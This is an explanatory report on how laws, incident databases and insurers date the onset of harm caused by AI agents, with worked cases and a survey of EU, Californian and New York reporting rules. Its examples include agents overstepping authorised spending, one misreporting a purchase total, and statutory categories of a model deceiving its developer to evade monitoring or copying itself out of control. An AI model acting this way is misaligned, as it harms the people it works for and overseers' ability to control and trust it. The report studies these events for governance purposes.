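# When harm from AI agents begins: onset rules for incident reporting and liability

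## The moments that could count as the start of harm

An onset rule sets the moment when harm counts as having begun for the purposes of a law, contract or database. Choosing that moment is often harder for an AI agent than for a car crash, because an agent works in many steps, sometimes over weeks, and can break its instructions well before anyone loses money. The choice affects when a report is due, how many incidents a regulator counts, whether it is too late to bring a legal claim and which insurance policy pays.

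An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps, with little human direction, by using tools such as a browser, code or payments. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives phone calls and online purchases as examples. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which a language model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. With an ordinary chatbot, an investigator may need to look at only one question and one answer. An agent leaves a much longer sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and interactions with its surroundings, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) calls a trajectory.

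The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an incident as an event or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Its *Name it to tame it* lists the qualifying harms: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) mention unauthorised purchases as an example of an agent incident in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*.

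A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an incident and finds that they disagree on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts events that nearly caused harm. The OECD's definition and the European Union's AI Act both require actual harm, and the OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard".

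These rules often refer to providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their own work. The AI Act's definition of a deployer, as reproduced by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, excludes personal, non-professional use. A firm that buys office equipment through an agent is therefore a deployer, but a private person who buys groceries through the same agent is not. Either one starts a delegation chain by giving the agent a task, and the chain grows when the agent passes part of the work to other agents.

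### One purchase, by the clock

In an invented case, a firm (the deployer) rents a purchasing agent from a software company (the provider). On Monday 2 March at 09:00, the firm's office manager tells the agent to replace the firm's old laptops for no more than €20,000. At 10:14 the agent finds a bulk discount, raises the quantity and approves a draft order for €31,000 in the firm's purchasing system. At 10:20 it sends the order to a supplier, whose system accepts it and sets the laptops aside.

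The supplier lets customers cancel free of charge for 24 hours, but nobody does. On Wednesday 4 March at 06:00 the bank transfers the money. A week later, on Wednesday 11 March at 14:30, a bookkeeper finds a payment that fits no budget. The bookkeeper tells the firm's compliance officer on Thursday at 09:15. On Monday 16 March at 16:00, after going through the agent's logs, the firm concludes that the overspend meets the legal definition of a reportable incident. (An overspend of €11,000 would probably fall below the threshold of existing AI laws, so this last step supposes a stricter one.)

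Seven moments in this story are candidates for the start of the harm or of the duty to report it.

| Moment | Definition | In the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First deviation | The first action outside what the user asked or permitted | Mon 2 March, 10:14 |
| First outside effect | The first unauthorised change to something that belongs to someone else | Mon 2 March, 10:20 |
| Point of no return | The moment after which nobody can prevent the damage | Tue 3 March, 10:20 |
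| First damage | The first loss or injury to an interest the law protects | Wed 4 March, 06:00 |
| Detection | The moment a person or monitor first notices a sign of the event | Wed 11 March, 14:30 |
| Awareness | The moment from which the law treats the organisation that must report as knowing of the incident | Thu 12 March, 09:15 |
| Determination | The moment that organisation concludes that the event meets the legal definition | Mon 16 March, 16:00 |

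First deviation comes earliest, and the agent's own logs should show it, but it depends on what the agent had permission to do, and permissions can be vague or change midway. Reid and colleagues describe a case similar to the laptop case. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, and the negotiation takes several days. Partway through, the manager notices that the figure should have been $10,000 and lowers the limit in the company's access system. The agent, which checked its authority only at the beginning, closes the deal above the new limit. It never deviated from the authority it had read, but by the company's system it deviated when it closed the deal.

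At the first outside effect, other people's affairs change. Until 10:20 on Monday, the firm could have deleted its draft without the supplier ever knowing. After that, the supplier had fewer laptops to sell. Reid and colleagues argue that an unsanctioned deal between organisations is hard to take back because the other side acts on it, by shipping goods, allocating stock or committing its own subcontractors.

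The point of no return depends on the supplier's terms and hardly at all on the agent's conduct. If the supplier had offered a 36-hour cancellation window, it would have fallen on Tuesday evening. Reid and colleagues recommend waiting periods of this kind so that a person can step in before a transaction clears. Chan and colleagues discuss rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions. A rollback after Wednesday morning would repair the firm's loss but not change when it occurred.

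Even the moment of first damage is open to argument. The firm's bank balance fell on Wednesday, but a lawyer could say the loss began at 10:20 on Tuesday, because from then on the firm owed money it could no longer avoid paying. The loss may also be smaller than the overspend if the laptops are worth what the firm paid. Who bears the loss is also unsettled. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted a speaker who described liability for unintended agent purchases as "wide open right now", with companies negotiating it between themselves.

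Detection, awareness and determination concern what people know. Even an unread alert can count as detection. If an automatic alert had arrived at 10:21 on Monday, detection would date from that minute, nine days before the bookkeeper looked. Awareness depends on whose knowledge the law attributes to the organisation. If a bookkeeper's knowledge counts as the firm's, the firm became aware on Wednesday afternoon rather than Thursday morning. If the provider has to report, it may become aware even later, when the firm contacts it. Determination depends on how long the organisation takes to investigate and decide, so it is the moment the organisation controls most.

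These distinctions hardly matter in a quick case. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler described asking Operator, an OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including tip and fees, although OpenAI's safeguards should have made it ask for confirmation first. Fowler had walked away from the computer and learned of the purchase minutes later from a credit card alert. Operator did report the purchase in its own window, but with the wrong total. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* gives a single date, 7 February 2025, which is enough for a sequence that took minutes. The laptop case runs from 2 to 16 March, so a single date leaves out most of what a regulator or a court would need.

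### The same moments in a different order

The table shows one of several possible sequences. Suppose the office manager reads the supplier's confirmation email at 15:00 on Monday and cancels at 15:10. Detection now comes before the point of no return, and the firm has had a near miss, with a first deviation and a first outside effect but apparently no first damage. However, the supplier held the laptops back for nearly five hours and may have turned another buyer away. If it did, the supplier suffered damage.

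Now suppose the manager reads the email at noon on Tuesday, an hour and forty minutes after the cancellation window closed and eighteen hours before the payment. Detection again comes before damage, but the manager can no longer prevent the loss. A rule that dates harm from the first damage would place the start on Wednesday, even though the firm had known since Tuesday that the loss was coming.

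An incident can also lack some of these moments. Ezell and colleagues cite an agent with remote access to a user's machine that altered the system until the computer no longer worked. The user suffered damage, but nothing belonging to anyone else changed, so there was no outside effect. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted user. Harm then follows without any deviation, so a rule that dates harm from the first deviation can't identify when it began.

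The moments an investigator can establish also depend on whose records are available. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines an agent that is told to find a shirt for under $30 without buying it, but orders it anyway. The agent's provider holds the instruction, the retailer holds the order and the payment service holds the charge. Each record may be accurate, yet none links the charge to the task. In the table's terms, first deviation appears only in the provider's records, first outside effect in the retailer's and first damage in the payment service's, so each company could in good faith report a different start time for the same event. Their clocks may also disagree. Pustozerova and colleagues list delays and inconsistent clocks among the technical difficulties of reporting on systems that run in parallel. A large error in either clock would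 make the six-minute interval between the firm's draft and the supplier's acceptance unreliable.

### Uses of the date

People want a date for the start of harm for at least five reasons, and the laptop case gives different answers for them.

The most pressing is the reporting deadline. A reporting clock is the period within which a report is due, counted from a moment fixed by law. Under the AI Act, as reproduced in activemind.legal's *Article 73*, a provider has at most 15 days to report most serious incidents, counted from the day it learns of them or, in some cases, the day the deployer does. If the laptop firm had 15 days from awareness, its report would be due on 27 March. Counted from first deviation, it would be due on 17 March, the day after the firm finished its assessment, and counted from determination, on 31 March. A bookkeeper who checked the accounts only at the end of the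 month would have missed the 17 March deadline before knowing it existed. That is a strong reason for counting from knowledge. But a clock based on knowledge gives a firm no incentive to look for incidents, because the later it notices one, the later its report is due.

The onset is worth recording even where no deadline depends on it, because organisations need a starting point to calculate how long they took to notice an incident. Sidhu and colleagues want organisations to set targets for the average of this delay, called the mean time to detection. In the laptop case, the delay is nine days if counted from the first deviation and seven if counted from the first damage.

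Onset rules also affect how many incidents are counted. Suppose the agent overspends again on Monday 9 March, this time on monitors, before anyone has noticed the laptops. Counting by first deviation gives two incidents, while counting by detection gives one, because the bookkeeper finds both payments in the same sitting. An aggregation rule settles such questions by treating several small related events as one incident, but Sidhu and colleagues still list as open problems when a single incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records, has a rule for one version of the problem. It separates the disclosure of a security flaw from a later wave of attacks through that flaw only when the attacks have a distinct source and raise their own question of realised harm.

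Investigators looking for causes usually need to go back further than any of the seven moments. Suppose an administrator at the laptop firm switched off the agent's confirmation step on Friday 27 February. An explanation of the overspend has to include that change, even though no harm began that day and no sensible reporting clock would start then. Similarly, in Luitel's example, the user may have granted the agent access to the shop weeks before the purchase. Ezell and colleagues treat an agent incident as the end of a chain of causes that runs from the system's design and training, through the tools and information it had in a particular setting, to an error in carrying out the task. To follow the chain, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools.

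The earlier date is still not the start of the harm, which is why the codebook behind *Whose Risks Count* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, generally excludes release and deployment dates. But the earlier date matters for keeping evidence. The AI Act requires organisations to keep logs for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this minimum period may end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker planted gradually.

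A limitation period is the time within which someone must bring a legal claim. In some legal systems it starts when the damage occurs, and in others when the claimant learns of it. A two-week gap between those moments seldom matters when the period lasts several years. But if an agent's error goes unnoticed for as long as the period itself, the starting point determines whether the claimant can still sue.

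A single day can determine which insurer covers a loss. Suppose the laptop firm's policy expires at midnight on Tuesday 3 March and a new insurer takes over. If coverage depends on when the wrongful act happened, the old insurer would cover the loss, because the agent approved and sent the order on Monday. The new insurer would cover it if coverage depends on when the loss occurs or when the firm discovers it.

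No single date suits all five purposes. A deadline is fair only if the person who must meet it can know that it has started, which favours a late moment. An investigation should start from an early one, because evidence is lost if it begins too late. Insurers need a moment that two companies can agree on from documents, and a bank transfer suits this much better than a judgement about what an agent had permission to do. Recording several labelled dates avoids the conflict with little extra work. The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose partly does this, with separate fields for start, detection and end. But it describes the start only as the date when the incident "first occurred", so a conscientious reporter at the laptop firm could still enter Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday.

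### When harm began and when the duty to report began

It is easy to confuse when harm began with when the duty to report it began, because many forms have a single box for the date of the incident and the person filling it in may well enter the day they heard about it. The start of harm depends on what happened, so later evidence can change the date. If the firm discovers in April that the agent had already approved an oversized order in January, the onset moves back by weeks. That discovery would not normally make the March report late, because the duty to report depends on the rule and on what the firm knew at the time.

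Harm and awareness can each occur without the other. From Wednesday 4 March to Wednesday 11 March, the firm had suffered a loss, but no awareness-based clock was running because nobody had noticed. In the version where the manager reads the email at noon on Tuesday, the firm knows before any harm has occurred. Pustozerova and colleagues stress that harm, not a compromised system alone, triggers the duty under Article 73. Under such a duty, the firm would have nothing to report until 06:00 on Wednesday.

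Other laws cover events that occur before any harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models, covers certain cases in which a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls and thereby shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has to have been harmed. A developer can therefore have a duty to report an event by a deadline even if harm never begins.

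Three patterns make the start of harm hard to place. When a single action does the damage, the action, its first effect on others and the resulting loss can be hours or days apart, as they are with the laptops. In accumulation, many small actions that are each acceptable alone add up to harm. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, describes the risk that a series of individually valid payments breaks an intended spending limit. In delegation, an agent hands work to other agents, so the first deviation may appear in one organisation's logs and the first damage in another's accounts.

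## How incident databases date the start of harm

Public incident databases draw on news articles, court filings and company statements, and seldom have access to an agent's logs or a firm's accounts. The dates they record therefore depend on what someone published and when. Two of the best-known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, can date the same event months apart.

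### How the two databases build their records

Contributors send articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or one they already have. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions and 1,460 incidents. In the database, a "report" is a source document with its own publication date, and an "incident ID" is the editors' short account of what happened, with a separate date. Several reports can support one incident, and a later lawsuit does not by itself create a second incident.

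*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) ranks the dates editors can give an incident. They use the date of the event if they can, then the date when harm first occurred, then the date of a filing or first report, and the article's publication date as a last resort. Because the event's date ranks above the harm's, editors can date near misses too. But when harm is delayed, the preferred date is earlier than the harm. Editors would probably date the laptop purchase to Monday 2 March, when the agent sent the order, not Wednesday, when the firm lost the money. If the choice isn't obvious, they can explain it in a note.

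The OECD's monitor dates each record by the publication date of the news report, according to the codebook behind *Whose Risks Count*. That date can be years after the harm began. The monitor is largely automated. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily process that starts with Event Registry, a service that groups news articles about the same event. Language models then classify each group as an incident, a hazard or neither, and write a title, a summary and other details from three of the articles.

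The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably become separate events. Mengesha and colleagues point out that coverage often continues for months or years, so one incident can become several entries. They looked for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries in the monitor for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. Some of the entries covered lawsuits, and those entries take their dates from news of the suit.

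### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Even careful editors sometimes can't date an incident, a problem that *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) calls temporal ambiguity. An incident may last for an unclear length of time, consist of events that are hard to separate, or leave it uncertain when harm occurred. The paper's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The families faced severe financial burdens, many children went into foster care, and the government resigned.

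Editors could date the start of harm to the introduction of the faulty algorithm, but Paeth and colleagues find it unclear when that happened. The end is also hard to date, because a family's debts and a child's time in foster care can outlast any correction to the software. Editors must also choose between one record for the whole scandal and one for each family. A single record needs one start date, even though the harm reached families at different times. Separate records could give each family its own date, such as the day it received the accusation, but one failure would appear as a very large number of incidents.

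Disinformation campaigns cause similar trouble. The database has a separate record for a fake video of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, while other records cover whole Russian campaigns that keep changing. The 2026 guide by Atherton and McGregor lets editors keep a record for a campaign alongside records for events within it, provided that the sources support each record and each is useful. This preserves the dates of both the campaign and its events, but anyone counting incidents has to avoid counting the same harm twice.

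### Rules for choosing a start date

The codebook behind *Whose Risks Count* has more detailed rules for deciding when harm began. The researchers needed this detail because they combined 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC Repository, and compared many of them with what companies had told investors beforehand. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the records and linked articles for each incident and applied the rules. It had to support every date with an exact quotation or enter "unknown".

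The coder (here, the language model) looks for the earliest date that the sources give for the harm itself, such as a crash, a first wrongful denial or the first exploitation of a security flaw. Several nearby dates don't qualify:

- a release or deployment, unless the system's only use is harmful, as with apps that make fake nude images
- a test, demonstration, patent, plan or press release
- a flaw that nobody exploited
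- a first report, lawsuit, notice or acknowledgement
- the publication date of an article

Of the seven moments in the laptop case, first damage is the closest match, and detection and awareness don't count. However, the first exploitation of a flaw may be only a first outside effect.

Often the sources show only that harm was already under way by some date. If an article says a practice has been going on "since at least November 2019", the coder enters November 2019 and marks it "no later than". A complaint or a company's acknowledgement can't serve as the start of harm, but it can give a "no later than" date if it predates the database's record. When the sources place the start between two events, the coder enters only the part of the date that both events share. For example, if harm began between a launch on 3 March 2026 and a report on 20 March 2026, the coder enters "March 2026".

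If harm built up over time, the coder uses the date of the first harmful interaction or output with a date in the sources. If police arrest the wrong person after a false facial match, the coder uses the date of the arrest. If a scheme existed before it used AI, the coder uses the date of the first harm involving AI.

Under these rules, harm in the Dutch case is dated from the first dated accusation in which the algorithm played a part, rather than from the algorithm's introduction. This is an improvement, because an accusation is more likely to have left a dated letter. But a coder cannot tell which accusations involved the algorithm without knowing when officials began using it, and that date is missing. The best available answer would probably be a "no later than" date.

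### A refund agent that runs for months

Suppose a travel company puts an agent in charge of refund requests on 12 January 2026. On 3 February the agent wrongly refuses a valid claim for €40, and it keeps refusing similar claims for months. A customer complains to a consumer authority on 20 April, a newspaper reports the story on 15 June, and a group of customers sues on 8 September. The date each incident database records depends on how much the newspaper found out.

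| What the newspaper established | AI Incident Database | Codebook | OECD monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first wrongful refusal was on 3 February | 3 February | 3 February | 15 June |
| A customer complained on 20 April | Probably 20 April | 20 April, "no later than" | 15 June |
| The refusals began between the launch and the complaint | Probably 20 April | 2026, stored as 1 January | 15 June |

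If the newspaper has seen the agent's logs, the AI Incident Database and the codebook give the same start date. The monitor's date is the same in every row, and news of the lawsuit would probably create a second entry in September.

The bottom row shows a weakness in the codebook. The coder enters "2026" because the January launch and the April complaint share only the year. The researchers treat a date known only to the year as 1 January in their calculations, which puts the start of the harm eleven days before the agent began work. The coder could equally defend 20 April as a "no later than" date, because the complaint came before the newspaper article. The codebook does not rank these two rules, which here give dates 109 days apart.

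If an incident is dated from the first harmful interaction, a €40 refusal marks its start, even though the incident may have become serious only after thousands of refusals. That date is right for measuring how long the agent malfunctioned, but it would be far too early for a reporting duty that covers only serious harm. The rule also assumes that at least one interaction was harmful by itself. If every action was acceptable alone, only an aggregation rule can supply a start date.

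An agent may also change while the harm continues. Paeth and colleagues note that a long incident can involve several versions of a system, which makes the incident's cause harder to analyse. If the provider had replaced the refund agent's underlying model on 1 March, the refusals before and after that day might have had different causes. Under the codebook, they would probably still be one incident, because a continuous episode involving the same system and company counts as one.

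It is less certain whether the researchers would recognise the episode as continuous. They first looked for matches among similar records dated within 45 days of each other, but the newspaper story and the lawsuit are 85 days apart. Later checks might connect them. The instruction in doubtful cases is to keep records separate, because a wrong match erases an incident, which is worse than leaving a duplicate.

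### How often the researchers found a start date

*Whose Risks Count* identifies a start date for 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents, or just under half. Among incidents with both dates known, the record date came a median of 117 days after the start date. The gap was 5 days or less in about a quarter of these cases, and 485 days (about sixteen months) or more in another quarter.

The median leaves out the 4,725 incidents with no known start. These probably include many cases of slow or widely spread harm, whose start is hardest to find, so the typical gap across all incidents may well be longer than 117 days. The median also leaves out harm that never reached a database. Mengesha and colleagues argue that slow, diffuse harm is among the least likely to be recorded, especially when it affects marginalised or remote groups.

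The record date used to calculate the 117-day gap comes from whichever database supplied the incident's identifier. The OECD's monitor uses a publication date, while the AI Incident Database uses the date its editors chose for the event. The gap therefore measures a delay in the news for some incidents and a disagreement between two readings of the sources for others, rather than the time someone took to notice the harm. The monitor supplied 6,129 of the 9,001 incidents, so news delay probably accounts for most of the gap.

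Rounding also distorts the gap. When only the year the harm began is known, recording the date as 1 January can lengthen the gap by almost twelve months. Using a "no later than" date can shorten it, because the harm may have begun earlier.

The choice of date had little effect on the study's main results. The researchers checked whether companies had warned investors about a type of risk before such an incident occurred. They could do this for 1,901 incidents, of which 1,036 had a start date and 865 had only a record date. When they used the record date for every incident, 106 of those with a start date changed from "not previously disclosed" to "previously disclosed", because the company had issued its warning after the harm began but before the record date. The share of incidents whose risk the company disclosed neither before nor afterwards fell only from 50% to 47%.

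Record dates are therefore good enough for an overall percentage of this kind, but much less reliable for judging one company. In those 106 cases, the choice of date determines whether the warning came before or after the harm began.

### Dates on reporting forms

An organisation that reports its own incident has better evidence than a database editor, but reporting forms leave many of the same questions open. Sidhu and colleagues compared a European Commission template, the OECD's common reporting framework, which lists 29 criteria, and a proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. All three cover the incident's timeline, though the details vary. The Commission's template includes separate start, end and detection dates but doesn't formally define them. It is also unclear whether a month and year are enough when the reporter doesn't know the day.

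In the template that Sidhu and colleagues propose, reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, which is simpler than recording a range. For harm that spreads slowly, they recommend recording when signs of it emerged, grew worse and stopped, and noting where the timing is imprecise. The OECD has been developing a way for people to submit incidents directly to its monitor, using the common framework. Submissions from people involved in an incident could provide dates that do not depend on press coverage.

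Sidhu and colleagues treat the boundaries of an incident as an open problem, and ask how to count harm from one model spread across many people or deployments. Their template, however, ends an incident on the date the system returned to normal functioning. For the refund agent, that would be the day the company repaired it, even if customers waited months longer for their money. In the Dutch case, the incident could have ended when the algorithm was corrected, while children were still in foster care.

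## What starts the clock under AI reporting laws

The AI reporting laws all start the clock when an organisation learns something about an incident, not on the day the harm began. Depending on the law, the organisation must have learned that an incident happened, that its own model played a part, or that the event meets a legal definition. The start of harm still matters, because most of these laws require a report only if some kind of harm has occurred.

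| Rule | The clock starts when | Time to report | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Probably no practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Voluntary, in use |
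| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident occurred (as a December 2025 account quoted it) | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House task force | Not specified | "Immediately" | Announced in October 2026 without penalties |

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

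The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market to report to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, of the country where the incident occurred. The AI Act treats a system as high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants or emergency calls, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. The purchasing agent in the laptop case would not qualify as high-risk.

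A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

These results begin at different moments. Serious harm to health or property begins roughly at first damage. A disruption of the power grid must be irreversible to count, so it begins at something like the point of no return. While engineers can still restore the grid, a provider could argue that it has no serious incident of this kind to report. An infringement of fundamental rights may not require measurable loss. If a recruitment agent unlawfully rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity, the infringement occurs with the rejection, whether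 or not she would have got the job.

The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of the incident. It is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". A widespread infringement is unlawful conduct that affects people in several member states. It can qualify when it is only likely to harm their collective interests, so this is the one case where the clock can start before any harm.

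The words "where applicable" leave some doubt about whose knowledge starts the clock. Article 26 of the Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and applies Article 73 to the deployer itself if it can't reach the provider. The words probably refer to a deployer in that position. If so, a provider's clock starts when the provider learns of the incident, even if a deployer has known for a week. If the deployer's knowledge started the provider's clock instead, reports would come in sooner, but a provider could miss the deadline before hearing of the incident.

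The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. It is unclear whether the delay covers incident reporting. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus moved the start date of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. Article 73, the incident reporting rule, is in Chapter IX, and its original start date was 2 August 2026.

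The best reading is that Article 73 formally applies but binds no one yet, so the practical effect is the same as if it had been postponed. Until the classification rules apply, no system is legally high-risk, and there are therefore no providers of high-risk systems to report incidents.

The European Commission's guidance is also late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It does not appear to have issued a final version, and the draft's announcement still gave August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty.

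### Suspecting a cause and establishing one

An investigator may know of the harm within hours but need weeks to find out whether an agent caused it. Suppose an ambulance service uses an agent to rank emergency calls. On 1 February 2028, the agent puts a caller with chest pain low in the queue, and the caller dies. On 2 February the service learns that a patient died after a long wait. On 7 February a supervisor begins to suspect the ranking, and on 8 February the service tells the agent's provider. On 1 March the provider's engineers establish that the agent caused the delay.

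For a death, Article 73 requires a report as soon as the provider or deployer suspects a causal relationship. The provider should therefore report on 8 February, when it hears of the suspicion, and must report by 18 February. If the deployer's knowledge counted, the deadline would be 12 February, or 17 February if the deployer became aware only when it connected the death with the agent.

If the patient had survived with serious brain damage, suspicion alone would not trigger an immediate report. The provider would have to report once it found a causal link reasonably likely, and no later than 23 February, 15 days after it heard about the incident. Both limits fall before 1 March, when the engineers finish.

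The outer limit makes sense only if it can start while the cause is still uncertain. A provider that has established the cause must already report immediately, so an outer limit that started at the same moment would add nothing. A provider would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that it was not aware of a serious incident until it knew the cause, because the definition requires that an AI system led to the harm. In the ambulance case, that argument would move the outer limit to 11 March.

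Starting the clock at every death near an AI system would be no better. Hospitals and ambulance services see many deaths, most of which have nothing to do with their software, so regulators would receive many reports about ordinary illness. The clock should probably start when the service knows of the harm and of some credible connection to the system, as it did on 7 February.

Article 73 allows for remaining uncertainty by letting the provider or deployer submit an incomplete first report and complete it later. By 18 February, the ambulance agent's provider could report the death, the time of the call, the version of the agent and the suspected ranking error, while leaving the cause open. The complete report could also correct the onset, for example if the provider found in the logs that the agent had been misranking similar calls since December. Article 73 sets no separate deadline for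 the complete report.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters for agents because the quickest repair may be to replace the model or clear the agent's memory, which may destroy the best evidence of when the problem began.

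### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Many agents run on general-purpose models, which are built for many uses. The AI Act has a separate duty for the most capable of these, called models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires their providers to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The postponement of the high-risk rules does not affect this reporting duty.

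The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Developers that sign its safety chapter promise a first report within 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the other harms in the AI Act's definition. The Code adds a 5-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, which include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and a model copying itself out of its developer's control.

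The Code's clock starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. This avoids the circular argument about Article 73, because the developer needs to know only of a connection, without having proved the cause. The rule may also start the clock later, since a developer might read in a newspaper that a bank lost millions and learn only weeks afterwards that the bank's agent ran on its model.

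The Code is more explicit than Article 73 about follow-up reporting. While an incident remains unresolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The reports must give the incident's start and end dates, or the best approximations if the exact dates are unclear, so the Code separates the onset of an incident from the moment that starts the reporting clock.

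Regulators are already using the reporting duty. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office about its models' intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. They argue that the intrusion was reportable but future incidents may not be. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

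### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They report to California's Office of Emergency Services. In the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a page in an online archive of AI laws, a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
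- harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Summaries of the law word these items differently, and small omissions change when the clock starts. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in March, and nobody is hurt until someone uses the stolen model to injure a person in August. Under the first item, the theft becomes a critical safety incident in August. A summary that left out the injury requirement would start the clock in March, five months too early.

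SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. It is unclear whether the actual harm must reach those figures before the risk counts as having materialised. If it must, an attack that seriously injures 10 people on the first day and 51 by the end of the week becomes reportable only at the end of the week. Neither SB 53 nor Article 73 has a general rule for adding up separate small harms.

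Only the fourth item can apply before any harm. Such an incident could be dated to the first deviation, when the model first deceives its developer, but the deception must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, and a developer may need to see several episodes to recognize that.

A developer ordinarily has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours from that discovery to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The two clocks can start on different days. A developer that discovers an incident on 1 June and discovers the imminent risk on 10 June has until 11 June to tell the authority and until 16 June to report to the Office.

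SB 53 does not define "discovering". The word could mean actual knowledge, and the statute leaves open whether one engineer's knowledge is enough. In disputes about limitation periods, California courts have read discovery more broadly, so that it can include what a reasonable investigation would have revealed. They may not read it as broadly for a reporting duty that carries penalties.

The statute makes an early report less risky by letting a developer file an amended one if it later learns more. But the reporting form must ask for "the date of the critical safety incident", so a developer whose model deceived it from April to July would have to choose one date or explain the range in the description.

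### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers similar developers but gives them much less time to report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and later signed those changes as Senate Bill 8828. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so as of December 2026 developers do not yet have to report under it.

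The amendment brought much of the law closer to California's. It adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million for a large frontier developer and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The reporting form described by IRMI, a publisher of guidance on risk and insurance, also has space for a single date. New York kept the main difference in timing, allowing 72 hours where California allows 15 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

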